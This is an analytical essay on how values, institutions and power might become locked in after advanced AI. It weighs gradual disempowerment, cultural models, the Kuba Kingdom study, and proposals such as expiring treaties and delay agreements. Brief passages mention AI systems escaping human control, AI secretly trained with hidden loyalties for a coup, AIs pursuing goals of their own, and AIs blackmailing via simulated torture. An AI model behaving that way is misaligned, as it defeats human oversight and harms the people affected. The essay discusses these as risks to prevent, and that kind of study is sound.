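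This account links values, institutions and power closely, but it doesn't predict that all three will freeze. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, perhaps so much that people can no longer understand or resist it. Elections might continue while laws grow too complex for anyone to follow without an AI. Humans would permanently lose influence over a culture that might be changing faster than ever.

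*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes another way values could freeze. Governments that leave more and more decisions to AI would lose the experts and habits they need to question it. The AI systems would then keep applying whatever values people had built into them decades earlier. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments adopt some standard safeguards. These estimates depend entirely on the simulation's assumptions, so they are poor guides to what will happen.

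### Who would be left with power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that these processes could leave most people powerless but doubts that they would do so to everyone. Wages might disappear, but humans would still own land, shares and machines. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of Maren's national income, and the nine families own 80 per cent of its capital. Ignoring their own wages, the families receive 32 per cent of all income (0.8 × 40). If AI takes over all the work and all income goes to the owners of capital, the families receive 80 per cent. Everyone else's share falls from 68 per cent to 20, but all the income still goes to humans.

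If AI systems earned their own wages, the critic argues, competition between easily copied machines might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax any surplus. The critic also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control when honest AI advisers could warn them. The critic concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in power. The critic estimates, while calling it a guess, that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

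Much of the disagreement is about whether people who own wealth but leave every decision to AI still have power. Kulveit and colleagues think that owners would gradually lose influence, because the decisions would become too fast and complicated for them to oversee. The critic replies that an AI that truly served its owners could give them more control, since it would be better than they are at getting what they want.

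The notes also describe a version in which everyone does lose power. About twenty leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete, and people gain an advantage by using AI systems that sometimes pursue pointless goals of their own. The people who use these systems adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that nobody should judge what an AI wants. Those who object use less AI and lose ground. In this version, a shift in power favours certain values, which then speed up the shift.

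Some critics question other parts of the argument. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) EA Forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people don't generally consider that bad. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

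If the critics are right about who keeps power, gradual disempowerment could still lead to a power lock-in. An elite might only have to leave markets and competition alone while everyone else lost influence.

### When one change undoes another

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe changes that reinforce one another. Bisin and Verdier offer a model of culture and institutions in which a change in one can either strengthen or weaken a change in the other. Their society contains two political groups, such as an elite and everyone else. The members of one group are divided between two sets of values, and *q* is the share of them who hold the first set. The group's weight in political decisions is β, which represents the society's institutions. In simplified notation, the two change from one period to the next as follows:

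change in β = α × P(β, q)

change in q = q(1 − q) × S(β, q)

P measures how the policy the government would choose if it could bind itself in advance differs from the policy it actually chooses. If the two differ, political weight moves towards whichever group can better correct the problem, at a speed set by the positive number α. S measures how much more successfully the first set of values spreads than the second, for instance because parents who hold it try harder to teach it. The factor q(1 − q) slows cultural change when nearly everyone in the group already holds the same values. The society comes to rest when political weight and culture both stop changing.

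Bisin and Verdier call culture and institutions complements if a change in one produces a response in the other that reinforces the change, and substitutes if the response counteracts it.

In the first, the elite consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live off taxes on workers, and a bourgeoisie that shares the workers' values. If the bourgeoisie is large enough, it gives workers some control over taxes, and they respond by working harder. Aristocrats then have less reason to raise their children to value leisure, so the bourgeoisie grows and wants to share still more power. If the society starts with too many aristocrats, this process may never begin, and heavy taxation persists.

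In the other example, a caste of corrupt bureaucrats faces a population in which some people are civic-minded. Wider political representation encourages civic-mindedness. But government works better when more people are civic-minded, so there is less need to extend representation further. A push towards democracy therefore has less effect than it would if values stayed the same.

The type of link affects how large a change becomes. Suppose a reform raises a group's political weight by 2 percentage points. The group's values change in response, which changes its political weight again, and this cycle repeats, with each change in weight *k* times the one before. If *k* is between −1 and 1, the total change is 2/(1 − *k*) percentage points.

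| Type of link | k | Successive changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements | 0.9 | 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … | 20 points |
| Moderate complements | 0.5 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … | 4 points |
| No link | 0 | 2 | 2 points |
| Substitutes | −0.5 | 2 − 1 + 0.5 − … | 1.3 points |

If *k* is 1 or more, the changes continue until one group has all the political weight or one set of values has disappeared. The chatbot users Qiu and colleagues describe lock in a false belief under a similar condition. Complements can thus freeze a society by driving it to an extreme, while substitutes can make it stable by cancelling part of every disturbance, as a thermostat does.

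In the model, values also settle when only institutions freeze. If β stays constant, *q* moves until it reaches a resting point, for both complements and substitutes. But this happens because the model leaves out inventions, migrants and new arguments, any of which could set values moving again.

Bisin and Verdier also limit their model by defining institutions as the relative political power of the two groups. They can therefore study how values interact with institutions and power combined, but not how institutions and power affect each other. A fixed β might represent Maren's charter, the rule of its families or both.

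Close links between values and power can also keep both from freezing. In a version of their model where each group contains people with different values, Bisin and Verdier find conditions under which power and values rise and fall forever. When a faction in the first group grows, that group gains power. The policies that follow help a faction in the second group to grow, which takes power away from the first group again. Similarly, the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto and the political theorist Gaetano Mosca thought that elites regularly replaced one another in cycles.

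### The Kuba Kingdom

Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, found that a strong state made people in central Africa less inclined to follow rules. Historians and sociologists have often assumed the opposite. The historian Eugen Weber, for instance, argued that the French state turned a diverse population into citizens who had learned to obey the law, pay taxes and serve in the army.

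An outsider named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom in the early seventeenth century. It had an unwritten constitution, taxes, a police force, and courts with juries and appeals. Most of its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chieftaincies. The kingdom grew until it reached several rivers. The peoples on either side had migrated to the region together and, according to oral tradition, shared an ancestor called Woot. One of these peoples, the Lele, remained outside the kingdom. Since the two sides had started with a similar culture, later differences between them might show the state's effects.

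Lowes and colleagues ran two experiments with 499 people. In one, participants could earn more by breaking the rules. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had cheated, but the researchers could measure how much cheating there was across a whole group. In the other, participants divided money in private and had a chance to steal some of it. People with Kuba ancestors broke the rules more often and stole more. The result was the same when the researchers compared only descendants of Woot inside and outside the kingdom (105 people), and when they compared the Lele with the Bushong, the people at the centre of the kingdom (82 people).

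The economist Guido Tabellini had already described a possible mechanism. Teaching children to be honest takes effort, and parents in his model care how their children behave, whatever the children's motives. If courts and police stop dishonest children from cheating, parents have less reason to make the effort. After several generations the state is still enforcing the rules, but fewer people would keep them without it. Kuba parents did consider teaching obedience and rule-following less important than other parents did. They considered imagination and originality about as important as other parents did, so they hadn't simply lost interest in teaching values.

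The difference was larger among the descendants of Woot than in the full sample. Lowes and colleagues infer that peoples with stronger norms were more likely to build a state, which would partly hide the state's effect in the wider comparison. If so, rule-following helped to create strong institutions, which then weakened it. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, values and institutions would be substitutes.

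The study is strong evidence that institutions don't always strengthen the values they enforce, but it concerns only one state, and its closest comparisons involve few people on either side of a single historical border. Another difference between the two sides might explain the result, although the researchers found no sign that current income, geography or treatment by later governments did. They also couldn't tell which part of the state had the effect, so a kingdom with courts but no police might have left different habits behind.

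An AGI that enforced a constitution forever might have a similar effect on a much larger scale. If citizens could never break the rules, they would have little reason to teach their children to respect them. The institution would stay frozen while the values behind it weakened. That would matter little while the AGI kept working, but if it ever failed, few people might want to restore the constitution.

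### Which comes first?

Enforcement is one way to preserve values, but it isn't always necessary. Some of the examples suggest that power comes first, because whoever holds it can decide which values survive. The Cathars' convictions didn't save them from a crusade, and Protestants and Catholics in England gained or lost official protection depending on who was queen. MacAskill similarly suggests that a group might secure its position first and fix laws later. But Confucian morality outlived many dynasties, and parents seem to have kept some hatreds alive in German towns under one government after another.

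MacAskill nevertheless cares more about whether values persist than about who rules, and he counts ideas about how people should reflect and change their minds as values. A dictator committed to listening to his critics might leave a better future than an elected government that had stopped listening to anyone. This judgement about importance is compatible with power coming first, since people may need power before they can make their values last.

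Values can also come first, so a sequence that seems to begin with power may begin with the convictions that led people to seek it. People often fight for power because they already believe in something, and what they do after winning depends partly on those beliefs. Innocent III, for example, held his religious beliefs before he launched the crusade against the Cathars.

The best argument for institutions is that they can carry both power and values across generations. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time. They wrote liberal principles into the Constitution, and those principles have survived in modified form for more than two centuries. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and helped set up AGI-enforced institutions based on the same ideas, people who died around 1800 would have influenced the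 distant future, even though none of them would still have power and no single family would have had to inherit it.

But the Constitution could preserve those values only because later Americans kept interpreting and defending it. The Kuba study suggests that successful institutions may make people less willing to interpret and defend them. Institutions can therefore preserve values for a long time, but not necessarily indefinitely.

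Values, institutions and power probably don't freeze in any general order. In Maren, the families won power, wrote a charter and then had schools teach their creed. In a country founded by a religious sect, the creed would come first. Elsewhere, an old council might outlast both its original members and their beliefs, then help a new group entrench itself. In each case, whichever freezes first has some influence over which version of the others survives.

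### Does strong coupling make three things one?

Heart failure can damage the kidneys by reducing their blood supply, and failing kidneys can strain the heart by making the body retain fluid. Many patients end up with both conditions. Doctors still treat the heart and the kidneys as separate organs, because either can fail first and each has problems of its own. Knowing about this connection helps doctors notice the second failure early.

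Close links between values, institutions and power would similarly explain why lock-ins occur together, but wouldn't make them a single phenomenon. Such links alone would make a "frozen society" a natural kind in Boyd's sense only if the three reinforced one another in most societies, and the evidence doesn't show that they do. In the Kuba Kingdom, a stronger state went with weaker norms. A firm belief in free elections makes it harder for any group to keep power. Bisin and Verdier's model allows for mutual reinforcement, changes that partly cancel out, and endless cycles.

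Even where the links reinforce one another, they take time and often depend on people who could act differently. Leaders who have secured ten years in office must still secure the next twenty, and someone must draft the laws they want to make permanent. Until then, their successors could inherit great power and use it to change everything else.

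## Does using one word for all three mislead strategy?

Values, institutions and power can freeze separately, but people who set priorities for the long-term future often use "lock-in" for all three. The shared term may be useful even if it covers several phenomena, because it can draw attention to neglected problems. But it may also lead people to support whatever "reduces lock-in" without asking which kind it reduces and whether it makes another kind more likely.

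### What the word adds to existential risk

Many people who wanted to improve the distant future used to concentrate on existential risk. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They say it would make sense if almost every likely future were either nearly worthless or extremely good, because then little would matter except avoiding the worthless ones. But they expect many futures in between. If several groups divide up space, for instance, those with good values might control a tenth of it, or half, or nine-tenths.

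Neither a mediocre constitution that lasts for a billion years nor an unfair division of the galaxies is necessarily an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi call such outcomes "lock-in", although five months earlier MacAskill had proposed "persistent path-dependence" as a better term. They think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They suggest avoiding bad lock-ins and improving those that happen anyway, as well as minimising existential risk.

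They illustrate the difference with an imaginary choice. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any such action into two parts:

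effect = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 1 means we take the action, and 0 means we don't. If K₀ is 100, the lower risk of extinction adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the damage to the future subtracts 1 × 5 = 5, so the world government leaves us 4 points worse off. Someone who followed Maxipok would form it anyway, even though it would be worth forming only if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse.

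The word "lock-in" gives people a reason to look for those 5 lost points but doesn't help them much in recovering any, because the loss comes from both authoritarian control and a lack of moral diversity. Regular elections to the world government, for example, might reduce authoritarian control without restoring moral diversity.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended Bostrom's rule by arguing that a heuristic can't be true or false. One could defend "lock-in" the same way, since somebody can use the word to find overlooked problems without claiming that they have a common cause. Alfie Lamerton, who started Formation Research, keeps the word for roughly this reason in *Here Are The Pathways* (2026). He grants that MacAskill's alternative may be more precise, but thinks "lock-in" is short and draws attention to bad outcomes that researchers in AI safety and governance mostly neglect.

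### Keeping decisions open to revision

Calling all three "lock-in" would be more useful if one remedy worked against all of them. The best candidate is to keep important decisions open to revision. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless their members reauthorise them, especially treaties on the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. They also suggest a temporary ban on settling or acquiring anything beyond Earth. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that we need better ways of handing parts of government over to AI.

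Suppose Maren's charter expired every 25 years unless the country renewed it. Reformers would no longer need every province's consent to remove a bad article, and the debate before each renewal might lead some people to question the creed. The nine families could lose their seats if all adults voted on renewal, but if only the Council voted, each renewal would give the families another chance to rewrite the rules in their own favour. So expiry dates help fairly directly against institutional lock-in, but against power lock-in only if someone other than the rulers can refuse to renew.

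Rulers can also remove the expiry date. In 2001 the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers under the Patriot Act and set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

Some decisions should be hard to revise because they keep other decisions open. If a country had to renew its commitment to free elections every ten years, a president who expected to lose could use the renewal to abolish them. Limits on AI development raise a similar problem. They may not prevent a race if governments can easily drop them, but an agreement that governments can never drop is itself an institutional lock-in. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing treaties to find suitable conditions for relaxing such limits, and notes that these conditions remain unclear.

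### Formation Research's map

Lamerton's post maps the ways lock-in might happen and the work that might prevent each. The first is AI systems escaping human control, which he considers the least neglected because many safety researchers already work on it. The table shows some of the others.

| Pathway | How it might happen | Work that might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Someone secretly trains a widely used AI to favour him | Audits for hidden loyalties; secure training |
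| War between great powers | The winner sets up a single world state | Human control of weapons; AI tools for negotiating and checking treaties |
| Democratic backsliding | Recommender systems and chatbots distort public debate | Ranking systems that reduce conflict; AI mediators |
| A few AI companies take most income | Automation removes workers' wages | Advance commitments to share windfall profits |
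| Politicised AI companies | Executives fund candidates and oppose regulation | Limits on political spending; public control of AI decisions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Society comes to rely on AI for most decisions | Public reports on where AI is replacing human influence |

Nearly all of these pathways change who has power. A commenter pointed out that the map left out what they considered the most important pathway apart from extinction, in which people successfully align an AI with the wrong values and the AI makes those values permanent. Humans might live well in such a future while other beings suffered endlessly for humans' slight convenience, as in factory farming but on a far larger scale. Lamerton agreed that this pathway was important and said he had covered it in an earlier post. It is a little worrying that a specialist's map of lock-in could omit the most direct route to value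 lock-in. But this is only one map, and Lamerton calls its categories somewhat arbitrary and some of its ideas outdated.

The same commenter called AI-driven power concentration a “weird category” to include. The commenter argued that concentrated power isn't bad in itself if the superintelligent AI in charge has good values, and that dispersed power can also end in catastrophe, for instance if competing AIs torture simulations of one another's owners as blackmail. The commenter thought this second danger seemed separate from lock-in and probably didn't belong on the map.

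Lamerton accepted both points. He replied that he was trying to prevent the worst cases, which are easier to identify than a good concentration of power. He added that research on lock-in focuses on stable or concentrated states because they share properties that people can target. If those states do share such properties, the single heading is justified. But the measures on his map have little in common. An audit for hidden loyalties wouldn't make a company share its profits, and a better recommender system wouldn't keep humans in control of weapons.

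He does name two mechanisms that apply broadly, uploaded minds and the error correction that keeps stored data intact. Governments might regulate uploading, but error correction is harder to target because ordinary computers already depend on it.

Lamerton also expects the pathways to reinforce one another, and he compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. This is a good reason to pursue several measures at once, provided that none of them weakens another.

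### An agreement that prevents a race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in the report's scenario. In a video about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the arrangement reversible. If the plan worked, neither country could use a sudden lead in AI to dominate the world, and people would have more time to think about which values they want to pass on.

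Jordan Arel argued on the EA Forum in August 2026 that such agreements might lead to permanent dictatorships. Suppose the deal promises each country a share of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population, and forbids outsiders to interfere there. If the promise is enforceable and one country is a dictatorship, its ruler could control an enormous number of future people for as long as the deal lasts. The agreement would prevent one power from ruling everybody, but it would also protect each government from its rivals, who have often helped bring down dictators.

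The plan may not be meant to give owners complete freedom. A comment on *AI 2040* mentions a supplement on governing space, which treats the exact definitions of torture and slavery as hard questions that superintelligent AI could help answer. That suggests some limits on what a ruler could do in his own territory. But a ban on torture and slavery would still leave him free to abolish elections and teach everyone the same creed.

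The technology that makes such an agreement reliable could also make rulers more secure. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the deal would become more stable as AI systems got better at enforcing it and as lie detection for humans improved, because a government planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a lie-detector test. A dictator could use the same test to ask his generals whether they were plotting against him.

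One defender of the plan argues in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that surveillance could be even worse under the main alternatives. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips that can cost $40,000 each. He expects the rules to annoy the chip industry a good deal but have little effect on freedom elsewhere. His reply answers the objection about surveillance of ordinary people better than it answers Arel's objection, which concerns what a government may do with its share once the agreement has secured it.

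### A constitution that nobody can amend

The drafters of West Germany's constitution remembered that Hitler had gained dictatorial power in 1933 through an act of parliament. In 1949 they therefore prohibited any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Even a party that won every seat in parliament couldn't legally set up a dictatorship. The clause guards against power lock-in by making part of an institution permanent, and it also makes a moral principle permanent.

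Few people object to that principle, but earlier drafters chose worse ones. The drafters of the 1787 US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that rule before then. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The drafters also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule has no expiry date and is still in force.

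Human judges and politicians can reinterpret or ignore even a clause they can't amend. An AGI that enforced the drafters' original meaning would remove this option. People who want to prevent AI-enabled coups might welcome such an AGI because no general could overrule it, while people who worry about value lock-in would first want to know who wrote the text. MacAskill and Assadi recommend putting humble and morally motivated people in charge of designing any institution that might become permanent. That could lead to better values being fixed, but it wouldn't make them easier to change later.

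### Dispersed power

Dispersing power is an obvious remedy for power lock-in, and it might also help to keep a wide range of values in play. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many "powerholders", meaning people who collectively shape the future, would be best for achieving a nearly ideal one. In the main model, powerholders buy resources in space at auction, and they belong to three groups. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" have equally ambitious plans that compete for the same resources. "Easygoers" bid for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies but care little about anything further away. The bodhisattvas and rivals therefore share the distant galaxies, and the fraction of possible value that the future achieves is:

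B / (B + R)

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single randomly chosen ruler would almost certainly be neither, so the expected value would be only 0.01 per cent of what is possible. It rises to about 9 per cent with a thousand powerholders, 43 per cent with ten thousand and 50 per cent with a hundred thousand. After that it hardly rises, because extra people add rivals as fast as bodhisattvas.

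Other models in the essay give similar results. Powerholders may think more carefully about their values if they have to argue with equals, but most of this benefit comes from having ten or a hundred powerholders rather than one. Adding more, up to about a million, also makes it easier to fund moral goods that everybody values slightly. But each addition raises the chance of including a "destroyer" who might ruin the future for everyone. If destroyers exist and could act alone, the best number in the main model is about ten thousand. The essay's overall estimate is between ten thousand and a million.

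These figures depend on guesses about how common each type of person is, and on the assumption that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. The essay leaves out fairness and legitimacy, and its author suspects that the true optimum is higher.

Even so, the models show that dispersing power does more to prevent value lock-in than power lock-in. Going from one ruler to ten thousand would help with both. But if a million people out of eight billion permanently shared all power, the remaining 99.99 per cent would have none. That might satisfy someone who cared only about moral diversity, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to prevent power lock-in. The essay concludes that we should worry more about coups by small groups than about broader concentrations of power, such as growing wealth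 inequality. That conclusion follows more easily if what matters is the range of values among those in charge.

Dispersal could also make the first division of easily defended star systems permanent, because nobody would be powerful enough to redistribute them. A world government could correct an unfair division later, though it might also abuse that power.

The table gives the likely direction of these effects and of those of two measures from MacAskill and Assadi's lists. The size of any of these effects is guesswork.

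| Measure | Power | Institutions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreement to delay superintelligence | Makes world domination less likely, but may secure each government at home | The agreement may become very hard to leave | Gives people time to reflect, but may protect a dictator's creed |
| Unamendable constitution | Makes coups harder | Fixes the rules | Fixes whatever morality the drafters wrote in |
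| Dispersed power | Prevents rule by one group | May make the first division of resources permanent | Keeps more values in play |
| Treaties that expire unless renewed | Helps only if people outside the ruling group can refuse | Helps | Helps where the treaty contains moral rules |
| Widespread moral debate before a lock-in | Little direct effect | May improve the rules people choose | Helps |

Only renewing treaties and encouraging moral debate seem to avoid doing serious harm in any column, and neither does much about power unless rulers cooperate.

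### Three risks of 20 per cent

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether lock-in is one risk or three. Suppose power, institutions and values each have an independent 20 per cent risk of lock-in, and a measure halves one of these risks, with or without a side effect on another.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 48.8% |
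| One risk halved | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 42.4% |
| One risk halved, another raised to 30% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 49.6% |

A measure that halves one risk lowers the total by only 6.4 percentage points, because the other two risks remain. If it also raises a second risk above about 28.9 per cent, the total will be higher than if nothing had been done.

If lock-in were a single risk of 20 per cent, halving it would leave 10 per cent. A planner who wrongly believed it was a single risk might fund the third option, expecting to halve the danger but slightly increasing it instead.

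Other things might matter besides the chance of at least one lock-in. In the third case, the average number of lock-ins stays at 0.6, and the chance of all three falls from 0.8 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Someone who mainly feared a completely frozen society would have reason to support the measure. So would someone who thought, as MacAskill does, that the persistence of values matters most, if the measure halved the risk of value lock-in.

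The real risks probably share some causes but not others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that locks in values, institutions and power together, and each also has an independent risk of about 11.1 per cent. The total risk for each is then 20 per cent, and the chance of at least one lock-in is 36.8 per cent. Halving the risk of the shared event reduces that chance to 33.3 per cent, while halving the independent risk for just one of the three reduces it slightly more, to 32.8 per cent. But halving the shared risk prevents more lock-ins on average, because it cuts the expected number from 0.6 to 0.47, compared with 0.55 for halving one independent risk. In this case it would make sense to look for shared causes without assuming that they are the only ones.

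### What happened to carbon lock-in

Climate researchers have used the same word for more than twenty years. In 2000 Gregory Unruh introduced "carbon lock-in" to explain why societies remain dependent on fossil fuels. As Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, report, he attributed this to “interlocking technological, institutional and social forces”. In 2016 Karen Seto and colleagues divided it into three kinds:

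- **Infrastructural:** a coal-fired power station may run for forty years once somebody has paid for it.
- **Institutional:** laws, subsidies and government departments favour the companies that already exist.
- **Behavioural:** people who are used to driving choose homes and jobs that they can reach only by car.

These three kinds of lock-in call for different policies. A government can refuse permission for new coal plants, withdraw subsidies, or build cycle paths and railways. Seto and colleagues still treated the three as closely connected, because new roads encourage driving, and drivers then vote for more roads.

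It is hard to show that the division changed the advice governments received, because climate advisers had recommended carbon taxes, building standards and better public transport long before 2016. Goldstein and colleagues found that most studies of carbon lock-in still concerned large infrastructure and institutions in industrialised countries. Their review covered academic writing in many disciplines but didn't test whether any government had acted on the division, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

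Their own list of sources of lock-in is longer. Besides infrastructure, it separately includes formal institutions, capture by elites, and values and mental models. These are close to the three categories of institutions, power and values, but the list also includes markets, capital, labour and several other sources.

One of their examples shows what can happen when a remedy doesn't match the source of a problem. Fishers on the Lake Chad floodplain knew that catches were falling but kept building canals, because demand for fish was high and they had already spent money on the canals. The authorities tried to stop construction and failed, since a rule was a weak remedy for a problem that came largely from money and habit.

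A measure can also help at first and do harm later. In parts of the Netherlands, Vietnam and Indonesia, embankments and water management protected people from floods and encouraged economic growth, but over longer periods they left more and more land below sea level. Two people could therefore disagree about whether an embankment was a success if one judged it over a decade and the other over a century.

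Goldstein and colleagues nevertheless recommend a broader concept of lock-in. They think fossil fuels count as locked in because so many sources keep them in use, at every scale from a household to the world economy. They also report that rapid change is possible when several sources change at the same time. This is a good argument for studying them together, even if each needs its own policy.

Carbon lock-in is an imperfect comparison for the lock-in of values, institutions and power because all three kinds of carbon lock-in have one measurable result, carbon dioxide emissions. A planner can therefore ask whether a railway or a new tax would prevent more tonnes of emissions per dollar. Planners have no comparable unit for deciding how much power lock-in to accept in exchange for less value lock-in. The nearest equivalent is the value of the future, and people who agree about a measure's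 effects may still disagree about how good the resulting future would be.

Calling something "locked in" can also discourage people from trying to change it. Goldstein and colleagues cite a warning that researchers who treat dependence on oil as inevitable repeat a story the industry itself has promoted. A regime could benefit in the same way if its opponents called it locked in before it was.

### How umbrella terms survive or collapse

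In a 1999 article, *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, the organisation theorists Paul Hirsch and Daniel Levin described what tends to happen to such umbrella concepts, broad ideas that people use loosely to cover a diverse set of phenomena. At first the concept creates excitement because it connects scattered research. Then critics, whom Hirsch and Levin call the validity police, object that researchers are measuring different things. Defenders respond by dividing the concept into types. After that, it may become coherent enough to survive, remain in dispute or collapse.

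Hirsch and Levin's main example is organisational effectiveness. Many researchers once studied what made organisations effective, but some measured profit, while others measured growth, survival or employee satisfaction. A firm could do well by one standard and badly by another. Typologies didn't produce agreement about which standard mattered, and researchers largely gave up the concept. Hirsch and Levin partly side with the critics of broad concepts. They think a field needs critics to keep those concepts from meaning everything, but also advocates to keep the field relevant to large questions.

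Writers seem to have started sorting lock-in into types. The EA Forum lists a 2023 attempt by Milan Weibel at a comprehensive typology of locked-in futures. Like "effectiveness", the word "lock-in" could prove too broad to guide strategy, since a measure can reduce one kind of lock-in while increasing another, just as a firm can raise profits while making its employees miserable.

Another way to divide the subject is by stage instead of by what freezes, as Stead and Hobbs do for power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. In their definition, AI first enables a small group to acquire power, the group then uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. They place the lock-in of values in the last stage, as one of five mechanisms that could make disempowerment permanent. Another is the loss of any need for human workers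 and soldiers.

People can use this division to decide when to act. Wider access to AI could prevent a group from gaining an advantage, courts could stop it from using that advantage against the public, and rival centres of power could keep its rule from becoming permanent. But because the framework begins with power, someone who relied on it alone would have no reason to look for the danger that a free society might gradually design its descendants to share one morality.
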